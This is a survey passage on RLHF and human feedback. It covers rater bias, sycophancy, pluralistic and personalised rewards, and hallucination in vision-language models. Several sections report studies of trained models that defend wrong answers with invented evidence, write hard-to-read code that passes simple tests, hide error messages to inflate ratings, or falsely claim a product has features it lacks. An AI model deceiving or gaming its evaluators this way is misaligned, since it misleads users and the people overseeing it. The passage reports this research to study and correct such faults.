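*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest recent study of group differences. The researchers work for Prolific, whose platform also supplied PRISM's participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the UK and the US talked to two anonymous models at once, on a subject of their choice and for at least three turns, and then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and used a statistical model to separate the effects of the three.

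Age affected the models' rankings most. Within an age group, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some changes in rank mean little. But the groups were of similar size, so noise probably does not explain why age had about twice the effect of the others. A panel of raters balanced by ethnicity and politics but made up mostly of young people would therefore miss the largest difference the study found.

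Participants declared a tie in 10% of cases when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. So in ordinary conversations, people usually saw no difference in how trustworthy two models were and chose between them for other reasons. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models.

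These studies compare whole models, and most concern questions of taste or values. A broader panel of raters helps with such questions, but not when raters of every background make the same mistake.

### Confident and agreeable answers

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers. But it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on their choices gave a much higher score to a confident but wrong account of US presidential elections, which said a candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win instead of 270, than to an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, and the reward model had been trained to score only text by language models, so the unfamiliar writing may partly explain the scores.

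Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of confidence more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024). They instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in assertive answers than the researchers' own more careful checks justified. They also gave factual errors too little weight in their overall preferences. Hosking and colleagues suggest asking about specific kinds of error instead of relying on one overall preference. Separate questions are not enough, though, because assertiveness also distorted the crowdworkers' judgements of factual accuracy. The researchers also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. The reward models that penalised "I'm not entirely sure" in Fein and colleagues' audit may have learned this from raters.

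In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to describe how the two answers in each comparison in Anthropic's helpfulness data differed, for instance in truthfulness or tone. They then estimated how well each difference predicted which answer the crowdworker chose. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors that an answer would be preferred. In a separate test with common misconceptions, both people and a reward model sometimes preferred a well-written answer endorsing the misconception to a correct one.

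Some of these raters may have shared the misconception. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers to messages they had written themselves, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be worst. As a remedy, Sharma's group changed the text that the reward model scored by adding a request for truthful answers. Best-of-N then selected less sycophantic answers, so the reward model could detect the truthful answer in many cases but did not reward it enough without the request.

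### Training that makes errors harder to spot

If raters miss certain errors, optimisation favours answers with those errors. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure both the model's accuracy and the evaluators'.

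People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had instructed them to mislead, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

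This is overoptimisation with human judges in place of a reward model's scores. It also undermines the usual evaluation, because a developer who asked these people to compare the models before and after training would have concluded that training worked. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading answers with probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Probes that work on models deliberately trained to deceive did not work here. The evaluators had little time and were not professional fact-checkers, so the size of the effect may differ for careful experts. However, developers collecting hundreds of thousands of comparisons rarely give raters much time either.

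### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an expert can go wrong if the important facts are out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues analysed raters who see only some of what a system did and have to guess the rest. Such a rater judges an observation o by the average reward of the situations s that might lie behind it:

r_judged(o) = Σ B(s|o) · r(s),

where B(s|o) is how likely the rater thinks situation s is, given o. Training then maximises r_judged instead of r.

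Suppose an agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and half of all attempts fail. The rater thinks a log without error messages means a 90% chance of success, so rates it 0.9·1 − 0.1·1 = 0.8. An agent that leaves errors visible gets an average rating of 0.5·0.8 − 0.5·1 = −0.1. An agent that hides all error messages always gets 0.8, although it succeeds no more often and leaves the user unaware of the failures.

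Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe a second fault, overjustification, in which the agent makes its work worse in order to make it look better. A successful installation with the plain log is worth 1, but the rater would judge the plain log at 0.8. If a long, detailed log proved that the installation had succeeded but lowered its value by 0.1 by wasting the user's time, the rater would judge it at 0.9. They prove that under certain conditions RLHF must lead to at least one of these faults.

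The first remedy is to make the reward model account for what the rater could see and believe. In the example, a developer who knew that the rater treated clean logs as a sign of success could correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that such a correction sometimes recovers the true reward up to a constant. They also prove that in other cases different true rewards produce exactly the same feedback, so the developer cannot distinguish them by collecting more comparisons and must let raters see more.

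### Feedback after the consequences

The value of advice often becomes clear only after someone has followed it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback given at the end of a conversation with feedback given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. In the main task, a chatbot knew the features and prices of three products and advised a customer who had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 got 0.8.

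With immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their utility fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase had met the customer's requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no television was suitable. The result also held for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and with both DPO and PPO.

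The simulation does not have to be very accurate for this to work. In ordinary RLHF, the chatbot can improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. If the simulator predicts the outcome without reading the conversation, its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Chatbots trained with hindsight also did better on tests of truthfulness, although all their training was about shopping.

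However, the customer during training was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which also simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. The experiment therefore shows what happens when evaluators are trusting, but not how trusting real customers are. Liang and colleagues did test the finished chatbots on people online, who were more satisfied and made better choices with the hindsight-trained version. The method also needs outcomes that a model can simulate. Checking whether a television has a feature is easy, but simulating the effects of medical or political advice is much harder.

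### Raters with AI help

Another way to improve judgements is to give raters an AI assistant. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues in which people favoured answers that supported their views and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced language models put more weight on correctness. People and models might therefore catch different faults. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Contractors who used its criticisms found more bugs than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model by itself.

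Code is a favourable case because raters can check whether a reported bug is real. When raters cannot check the assistant's claims, they may adopt its biases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how people and language models together selected the comparisons used to train a family of leading reward models, and acknowledges that filtering with language models inevitably introduces biases. Wang and colleagues found that one of these reward models, Skywork-V2-8B, rewards believable but false details. Their audit does not show whether the people, the language models or the base model caused this. To find out, a developer would have to give the same comparisons, some with known errors, to raters with and without the assistant, and record which errors each group missed.

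## Trials of methods that preserve disagreement among raters

Better information can correct a rater's mistakes, but two well-informed raters may still prefer answers of different lengths or answers that reflect different values. Researchers have tested several ways to preserve this disagreement instead of averaging the raters' preferences into one reward. The methods differ in how much information they require about each rater and in whether they produce the same policy for everyone. Most of the trials used simulated raters, so the few results from real people deserve more weight.

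### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning works without knowing who made each comparison. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that answer y_w beats answer y_l is

Φ( (μ_w − μ_l) / √(s_w² + s_l²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1 and 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the first answer wins 92% of comparisons. If the first answer's standard deviation is 2, it wins only 69%, because many raters value it far below its mean.

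One comparison per rater is enough to estimate the spread, because the spread affects how often an answer is preferred to other answers of different quality. An answer that half the raters love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against almost any other answer, whereas a mediocre answer beats poor ones and loses to good ones. The method cannot distinguish a wide spread caused by groups with different tastes from one caused by individuals who choose inconsistently. It also gives every user the same scores, so it can identify a divisive answer but can't predict whether a particular person will like it.

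Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons. Crowdworkers had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model was not given this information. When it was trained on both halves, differences between the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in its scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness half alone and 77% for the harmlessness half. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria. Although the choices came from real people, the disagreement came from their instructions rather than from differences between them.

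The team also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Two distributional models did worse when judged by their mean scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When each answer was scored by the first percentile of its distribution instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the ordinary model's. This rule effectively lets 1% of raters veto an answer, which may be sensible for dangerous requests but would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about tone.

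A normal distribution also poorly describes the scores of raters who split into two camps. If half the raters value an answer at 2 and half at −2, the fitted curve peaks at 0, although no rater gave that score. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) assume no particular shape for the distribution of scores. They add random noise to known scores and train a small network to remove it, given a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one possible score. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have several peaks.

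The main version was trained on 569,000 answers scored on up to 19 attributes, with no record of who gave each score. It averaged 66.2 across standard benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. But the best ordinary model of similar size in the comparison averaged 76.9, so the choice of output affects accuracy less than other differences between reward models, probably including their training data.

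The more relevant test used HelpSteer2, where several people had rated each answer from 0 to 4. The researchers measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the observed one. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model also did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others. Its predictions had several peaks for 63% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. Each answer had only three to five ratings, so the observed distributions are rough.

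The diffusion model's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when it abstained on the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where its scores overlapped most. An ordinary reward model could also abstain when two scores are close, so the gain may not be due entirely to predicting a distribution. A policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 71.5 and 73.6 for policies trained with two ordinary reward models. However, Wang and colleagues normally reduce the sample of scores to its mean for RLHF, which discards the disagreement before it can affect the policy.

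### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows which comparisons came from the same person can look for groups of raters with similar preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit each model to the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer has to choose the number of groups but doesn't need to know the raters' ages, nationalities or other characteristics.

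The number of comparisons needed to identify a rater's group depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and a rater picks their own group's favourite 70% of the time and the other group's 30% of the time. One comparison then identifies the right group 70% of the time, five comparisons 84%, and eleven 92%.

The policy is then trained to maximise

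min over groups g of E[ r_g(x,y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group. Everyone gets the same policy, so a new user doesn't have to supply any comparisons. But the method doesn't protect groups that were absent from the training data, because it takes the minimum only over known groups.

All the raters in the trials were simulated. The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences about style. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the choices of both with about 70% accuracy. When one group was twice as large, accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

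The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answters with those of the original model. For three pairs of groups, the policies trained on a single reward from ten-to-one data won 45–46% of the time by the minority's standards, while the MaxMin policies won 56–60%. This comparison favors MaxMin because its reward models learned from groups of equal size. Policies trained on a single reward from equal groups won 52–54% by the same standards, so MaxMin's lead was about 2 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so these gaps could be due to chance.

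Finding the worst-off group also requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons alone do not determine. Even with a fair common scale, the rule can impose large losses on some people for small gains to others. If one policy gives 99% of people a satisfaction of 0.9 and the remaining 1% a satisfaction of 0.1, MaxMin would rank it below a policy that gives the two groups 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies trained for different preferences that needs less computation, treats MaxMin as a generalisation of optimising a weighted sum of rewards. The worst case determines the weights, so a group's size does not affect them.

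### Inferring a person's reward

Instead of finding one compromise, a developer can give each person their own reward. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a network called an encoder to turn a few of a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then takes z as an additional input:

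P(y_w beats y_l | x, z) = σ( r(x,y_w,z) − r(x,y_l,z) ).

The researchers train both networks together to predict the person's other choices. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and a penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed one unless the comparisons justify a difference. For a new user, the method needs answers to two to eight questions, but no retraining or personal details. If the answers are uninformative, the reward is roughly the average one. But the encoder can detect only the kinds of difference present in its training data, so a person with unfamiliar preferences may get the reward of someone who is only similar to them.

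In the main trials, each simulated user chose answers by their scores for a single attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user, a reward model based on GPT-2 reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for a single reward and 49.6% for distributional preference learning. With four types, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%. The researchers had removed pairs on which all the users agreed. When two equally common types of user always disagree, no model can exceed 50% without information about which type is choosing, so the baselines could not have beaten chance in the two-type trial. The results show that the encoder can identify a user's type, but not how much real people would gain.

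The method still beat the baselines when the researchers reversed a quarter of the new users' answers. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. But two or four clearly separated types of user are easy to tell apart, and real people differ in many more ways. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

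The learned rewards also had very different scales for different people, which made it harder to train one policy for all of them. In the robot tasks, the researchers replaced each score with the average probability that the person would prefer the outcome to others in the data. This puts everyone's scores between 0 and 1, but it does not show whether one person cares more than another.

Later tests include some real users. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) assembled data from 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 723 PRISM participants. It kept people with at least five comparisons, questions that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. *PEARL* (2026) kept only 18.5% of PRISM's interactions, mainly because it dropped those with similar ratings. Such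 filters make differences between people easier to study, but they make personalisation look more useful than it would be in ordinary conversations.

Gains are much smaller with real users than with simulated ones. *PerSPL* (2026) tested 38 Chatbot Arena users. Given 12 comparisons from each user not seen in training, its method predicted their choices 2.7 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier personalised method (interval 1.1 to 4.3 points). *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses data from 1,287 PRISM participants and from 40 raters of summaries, who each made thousands of comparisons. Its method receives 50 comparisons from each new rater of summaries, far more than most users would supply. *P-GenRM* (2026) also tests on real users. Its reward model writes out an evaluation before scoring, which makes it slower. But simulated users remain common, and *Using Context Is Not Enough*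 (2026) uses them in all three of its benchmarks.

### A blind test with the people themselves

Predicting which existing answer people prefer is easier than writing answers they like better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task by inviting PRISM participants back two years later. Each of the 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its standard training. The researchers trained a second version with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices, and a third with a personalised form of DPO. The fourth model received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

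Personalised DPO addresses the same problem without a separate reward model. It learns ten vectors for each person and places them before the prompt. It builds these vectors from components shared by everyone, so one person's data can improve the vectors of people with similar tastes. Training also includes a generic user, whose vectors are used for anyone new. The method needs an identifier for each person but no demographic information.

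Participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the standard one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points higher. Training on pooled preferences therefore produced about three quarters of the gain. The remaining 1.5-point difference between the personalised and pooled models was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each of them first was not.

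The trained models wrote longer answers, and the odds that participants chose a first answer rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the standard one, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage. Length also explained much of the prompted model's poor result, since its answers were the shortest. PRISM contains a modest amount of feedback from each person, all of it on short answers from 2023 models, so more or fresher data might make personalisation more valuable. Participants' wishes had changed little, though, and 92% said the description they wrote in 2023 still fitted them.

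The experiment also tested simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile, and reproduced the overall ranking of the four models. But it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This rose to 40% when it read the participant's conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for choosing a model that suits people on average, but they are a poor test of whether a method achieves the aim of personalisation, which is to suit the individual.

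### Personal or shared rewards

A developer can respect disagreement in several ways, and the choice between them is partly moral. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three senses of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
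- A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalised reward models in this category.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Distributional preference learning does not produce this by itself, since it predicts a spread of scores and leaves the policy's behaviour open.

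Giving every user the full range of reasonable views exposes people to other opinions and requires no data about the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. However, somebody must decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that including too many creates a false balance between strong and weak claims. They suggest stating how much support each view has, but models did this badly when they wrote. A response that covers many views also cannot satisfy someone who wants a short answer.

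A model that matches a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey but much less useful for giving factual advice, because it would repeat common errors. The developer also has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users worldwide.

The argument for personal rewards is that a shared one can fail people to whom an answer matters a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. A reward fitted to everyone's choices therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority and badly hurts those who need the money. A personal reward could avoid this if a student's earlier choices reveal the need, but those of a student who has never heard of the grant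 may not.

However, a personal reward can reinforce what people already believe. If somebody repeatedly prefers answers that endorse a false claim, a personal reward learns to favour such answers, whereas with a pooled reward better-informed raters can outvote that person. The *PRISM-X* trial gives some reason for concern. An automated grader scored the two models trained on preferences, one personalised and one pooled, 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the other two, and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length. Because the comparison groups the personalised and pooled models together, it is not evidence that a pooled reward prevents flattery, which it would preserve if most raters enjoyed it.

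Personalisation is easiest to defend when developers limit what it can change. A developer could let personal rewards control length, format and tone while keeping shared standards for accuracy and safety. Length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement in the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, so even this restricted form would address many of the disagreements. It also fits what people say they want. Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated the acceptability of personalisation based on explicit choices and stated wishes at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

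Defenders of a shared reward can reply that it need not follow the majority. Training for the worst-off group, or protecting certain interests regardless of the vote, would help minorities without giving everyone a separate version of the facts. This works when a compromise exists, but one answer cannot satisfy both raters who want brevity and raters who want detail. On religious or political questions, people may also disagree about whether something is a matter of taste or a shared standard. Laboratories have tried asking the public to help set such rules, which at least makes the choice explicit. Many researchers leave it implicit. In the papers that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed, the most common label for the intended behaviour was "underspecified", and researchers rarely justified their choices with a theory of what makes behaviour socially desirable.

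The evidence from real people supports using pooled feedback from a diverse group by default and adding personal rewards for matters of style. Pooled feedback produced most of the measured improvement. Extending personal rewards to factual or moral questions would need evidence that people are better off afterwards, which ratings given at the end of a short conversation cannot provide.

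## Training experiments with images, video and sound

Almost all the experiments described so far used only text. When a prompt also contains a picture, an answer can be fluent, polite and of a sensible length, and still describe something the picture does not show, which researchers call a hallucination. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people check 146 answers from each of several vision-language models. GPT-4V, the strongest of them, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers, and the existing open models in 61% to 83%. Those models are now nearly three years old, but the same problem affects any reward learned from comparisons.

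Adding an image m hardly changes the mathematics. The policy becomes π(y|m,x), the reward model gives a score r(m,x,y), and the Bradley–Terry loss compares r(m,x,y_w) with r(m,x,y_l). Raters now have to check each claim against the picture, which takes much longer than judging how an answer reads. But the loss doesn't force the score to depend on m. Suppose the wording alone identifies the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons, perhaps because one style of writing usually wins. A reward model that ignores the picture can then reach 80% accuracy, and it will do equally well on held-out comparisons, which contain the same regularity. To detect this shortcut, a developer can score the same comparisons again with the pictures removed or swapped. If accuracy barely changes, the reward model was using only the text.

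Some hallucinations originate before preference training. LLaVA, an open model used in many of these experiments, learned from about 150,000 conversations that a text-only version of GPT-4 had written from captions and the positions of labelled objects. GPT-4 never saw the pictures, so some of the conversations contradict them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) add in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that the people or models who write demonstrations don't know what the policy can see, so a policy trained to imitate details it cannot make out learns to guess. Yu and colleagues also point to the random cropping that developers often use to add variety to training images, since a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions.

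### Giving the reward model the facts

Sun and colleagues describe their model, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The researchers fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty on about 72,000 prompts.

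In early runs the reward model often failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. It had started from the same supervised model as the policy, so it was just as poor at interpreting pictures. Collecting new comparisons would have been expensive and might not have helped a reward model that could not detect the errors. The team instead gave the reward model extra information about each picture, such as five existing captions, both in training and when scoring answers. With the caption "a motorcycle parked by a road", for example, the reward model can reject an answer about the rider without recognising anything in the image. The researchers also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known answer, and penalised length because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

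Sun and colleagues tested the models on MMHal-Bench, their own set of 96 questions. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, using a human-written answer and a list of objects in the picture for reference. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 1.8 after supervised training, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF, and 2.1 after RLHF with the captions and penalties. On a test of general answer quality, also judged by GPT-4, ordinary RLHF raised the score from 86.3 to 93.4, and the full method added another 0.7. Ordinary RLHF therefore improved GPT-4's ratings of general quality without making the answers more accurate. Sun and colleagues attribute this to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions, because the penalties may account for some of the improvement.

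The paper's headline figure is a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other models, but reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 1.3. Supervised training on better data, taken from existing human annotations, added 0.5, and reinforcement learning added 0.3, bringing the score to 2.1. When Yu and colleagues had people check the answers, LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 72.6% of them, compared with 80.8% for LLaVA.

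Researchers disagree about how far GPT-4's scores can be trusted. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination. They tested it on answers from two models, and had chosen the questions using one of those models' failures. High agreement is easy to reach if nearly all of a model's answers contain hallucinations. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same questions because the written descriptions of the pictures were incomplete, and they used human checkers instead. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

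### Correcting the wrong words

When raters choose between two long descriptions, their choice gives little information about which words were wrong. One description may get the number of people right and the time on the clock wrong, while the other does the reverse, so raters struggle to choose. Even a clear choice doesn't provide the correct time. Yu and colleagues therefore asked people to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of an answer. They used the corrected version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Since the two share most of their wording, differences in length and style can't explain much of the preference.

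The team collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The rest concerned attributes, actions and other errors.

For training they modified DPO so that corrected words count for more. In place of log π(y|m,x), the loss uses

( Σ_unchanged log p + γ · Σ_corrected log p ) / ( n_unchanged + γ · n_corrected ),

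where p is the probability of each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens, the two n's count the tokens of each kind, and γ is 5. In an answer of 60 tokens with 10 corrected ones, the corrected tokens get half the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by the weighted count prevents long answers from getting larger scores just for being long.

The starting model was Muffin, whose language model has 13 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that training reduced its hallucination rate by 34.8%. This is a relative reduction and covers only errors about objects, which appeared in 33.6% of answers before training and 21.9% after. The rate for all kinds of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, or by about a quarter.

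Half of that fall came from fine-tuning Muffin on an existing dataset of human-written answers to questions about pictures, which reduced the rate to 65.1% without any preference training. Ordinary DPO on the corrections then gave 57.5%, and the weighted loss gave 55.5%. The difference between these last two results is three answers out of 146, which could easily be chance. The evidence for collecting corrections is therefore much stronger than the evidence for weighting them.

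Training on corrections also seemed to need far less data. With only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 ranked comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. But those comparisons were between another model's answers, whereas the corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes. Applying the same correction data and method to LLaVA reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. Some of the advantage may therefore come from using feedback on the policy's own answers.

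The training made the model less helpful at some tasks. GPT-4's scores for the model fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 on complex reasoning, though they rose from 89.3 to 93.1 on conversation.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether models mention objects because a scene makes them likely, such as people in a street. Models hallucinated common objects more often in scenes where those objects usually appear. The increase was smallest for the model trained on corrections, at 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. Training had made these errors rare, but the type of scene still affected how often they occurred. In street scenes, the trained model's rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, while LLaVA 1.5's rose by about a third, from 20.6% to 28.0%.

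### Comparing pictures as well as answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested in *mDPO* whether preference training uses the images. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons with DPO, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well or slightly better. This suggests that the images contributed little, though the test is small and similar scores do not prove that the two models learned the same thing. In the paper's examples, the model trained with ordinary DPO accepts a false description in the question or gives a plausible guess.

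Their remedy adds comparisons in which only the picture differs. The question and the preferred answer stay the same, and the rejected picture m′ is a random crop covering less than a fifth of the original. Write

ρ(m,x,y) = λ · log( π(y|m,x) / π_ref(y|m,x) )

for the reward that DPO implies. The full loss is then

−log σ( ρ(m,x,y_w) − ρ(m,x,y_l) ) − log σ( ρ(m,x,y_w) − ρ(m′,x,y_w) ) − log σ( ρ(m,x,y_w) − δ ).

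The first term is ordinary DPO. If training makes the preferred answer more likely by the same factor for both pictures, the second term stays at −log σ(0), about 0.69. The policy can lower it only by responding differently to the two pictures. Yu and colleagues attributed some hallucination to random crops, because the policy learned to give the full description of a cropped picture. This method uses the same mismatch as an example of what to avoid.

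The third term addresses a separate weakness of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. At λ = 1, for example, if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the gap grows by 1.61 and the loss falls. With δ set to 0, as in the main experiments, the third term discourages the policy from making the preferred answer less likely than it is under the reference policy.

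The researchers compared this loss with ordinary DPO on the same 10,000 comparisons, for Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination on three tests. GPT-4 judges the answers in the first test, and the other two check each answer against a list of objects in the picture.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, MMHal-Bench | 58% | 56% | 42% |
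| Bunny, Object HalBench | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Bunny, AMBER | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5, MMHal-Bench | 57% | 65% | 54% |
| LLaVA 1.5, Object HalBench | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5, AMBER | 34.7% | 34.5% | 24.5% |

Ordinary DPO made little difference on most of these tests and made LLaVA 1.5 worse on one. The new loss beat it in every case, though it improved LLaVA 1.5 by only three points on MMHal-Bench. Domain experts who compared Bunny's answers preferred those from ordinary DPO only 11% of the time. Bunny improved partly by saying less, since it mentioned 67.4% of the objects in a picture, down from 75.6%. More training comparisons did not help ordinary DPO, as one would expect if it was learning mostly from the text.

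### Larger datasets, and the style of the winner

These experiments concentrated on hallucination and used at most 10,000 comparisons. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether human preferences could improve a vision-language model more generally. From 10 million examples, they selected about 30,000 prompts, including 4,235 about video and 1,999 about safety. Several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each prompt. More than 50 annotators then scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics, ranked them and explained their rankings. This took two months and produced over 120,000 comparisons. An annotator wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a prompt were equally bad, and deliberately added errors to one when they were equally good.

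The reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Its training combines ordinary next-word prediction on the critiques with the loss

−log σ( r(x,y_w,c_w) − r(x,y_l,c_l) ),

where x includes the picture and c is the critique of each answer. The annotators' explanations were accurate but too short to help much, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new claims. During training the scores depend on these expanded human critiques, whereas in use the reward model has to rely on critiques it wrote itself, which may contain mistakes about the picture.

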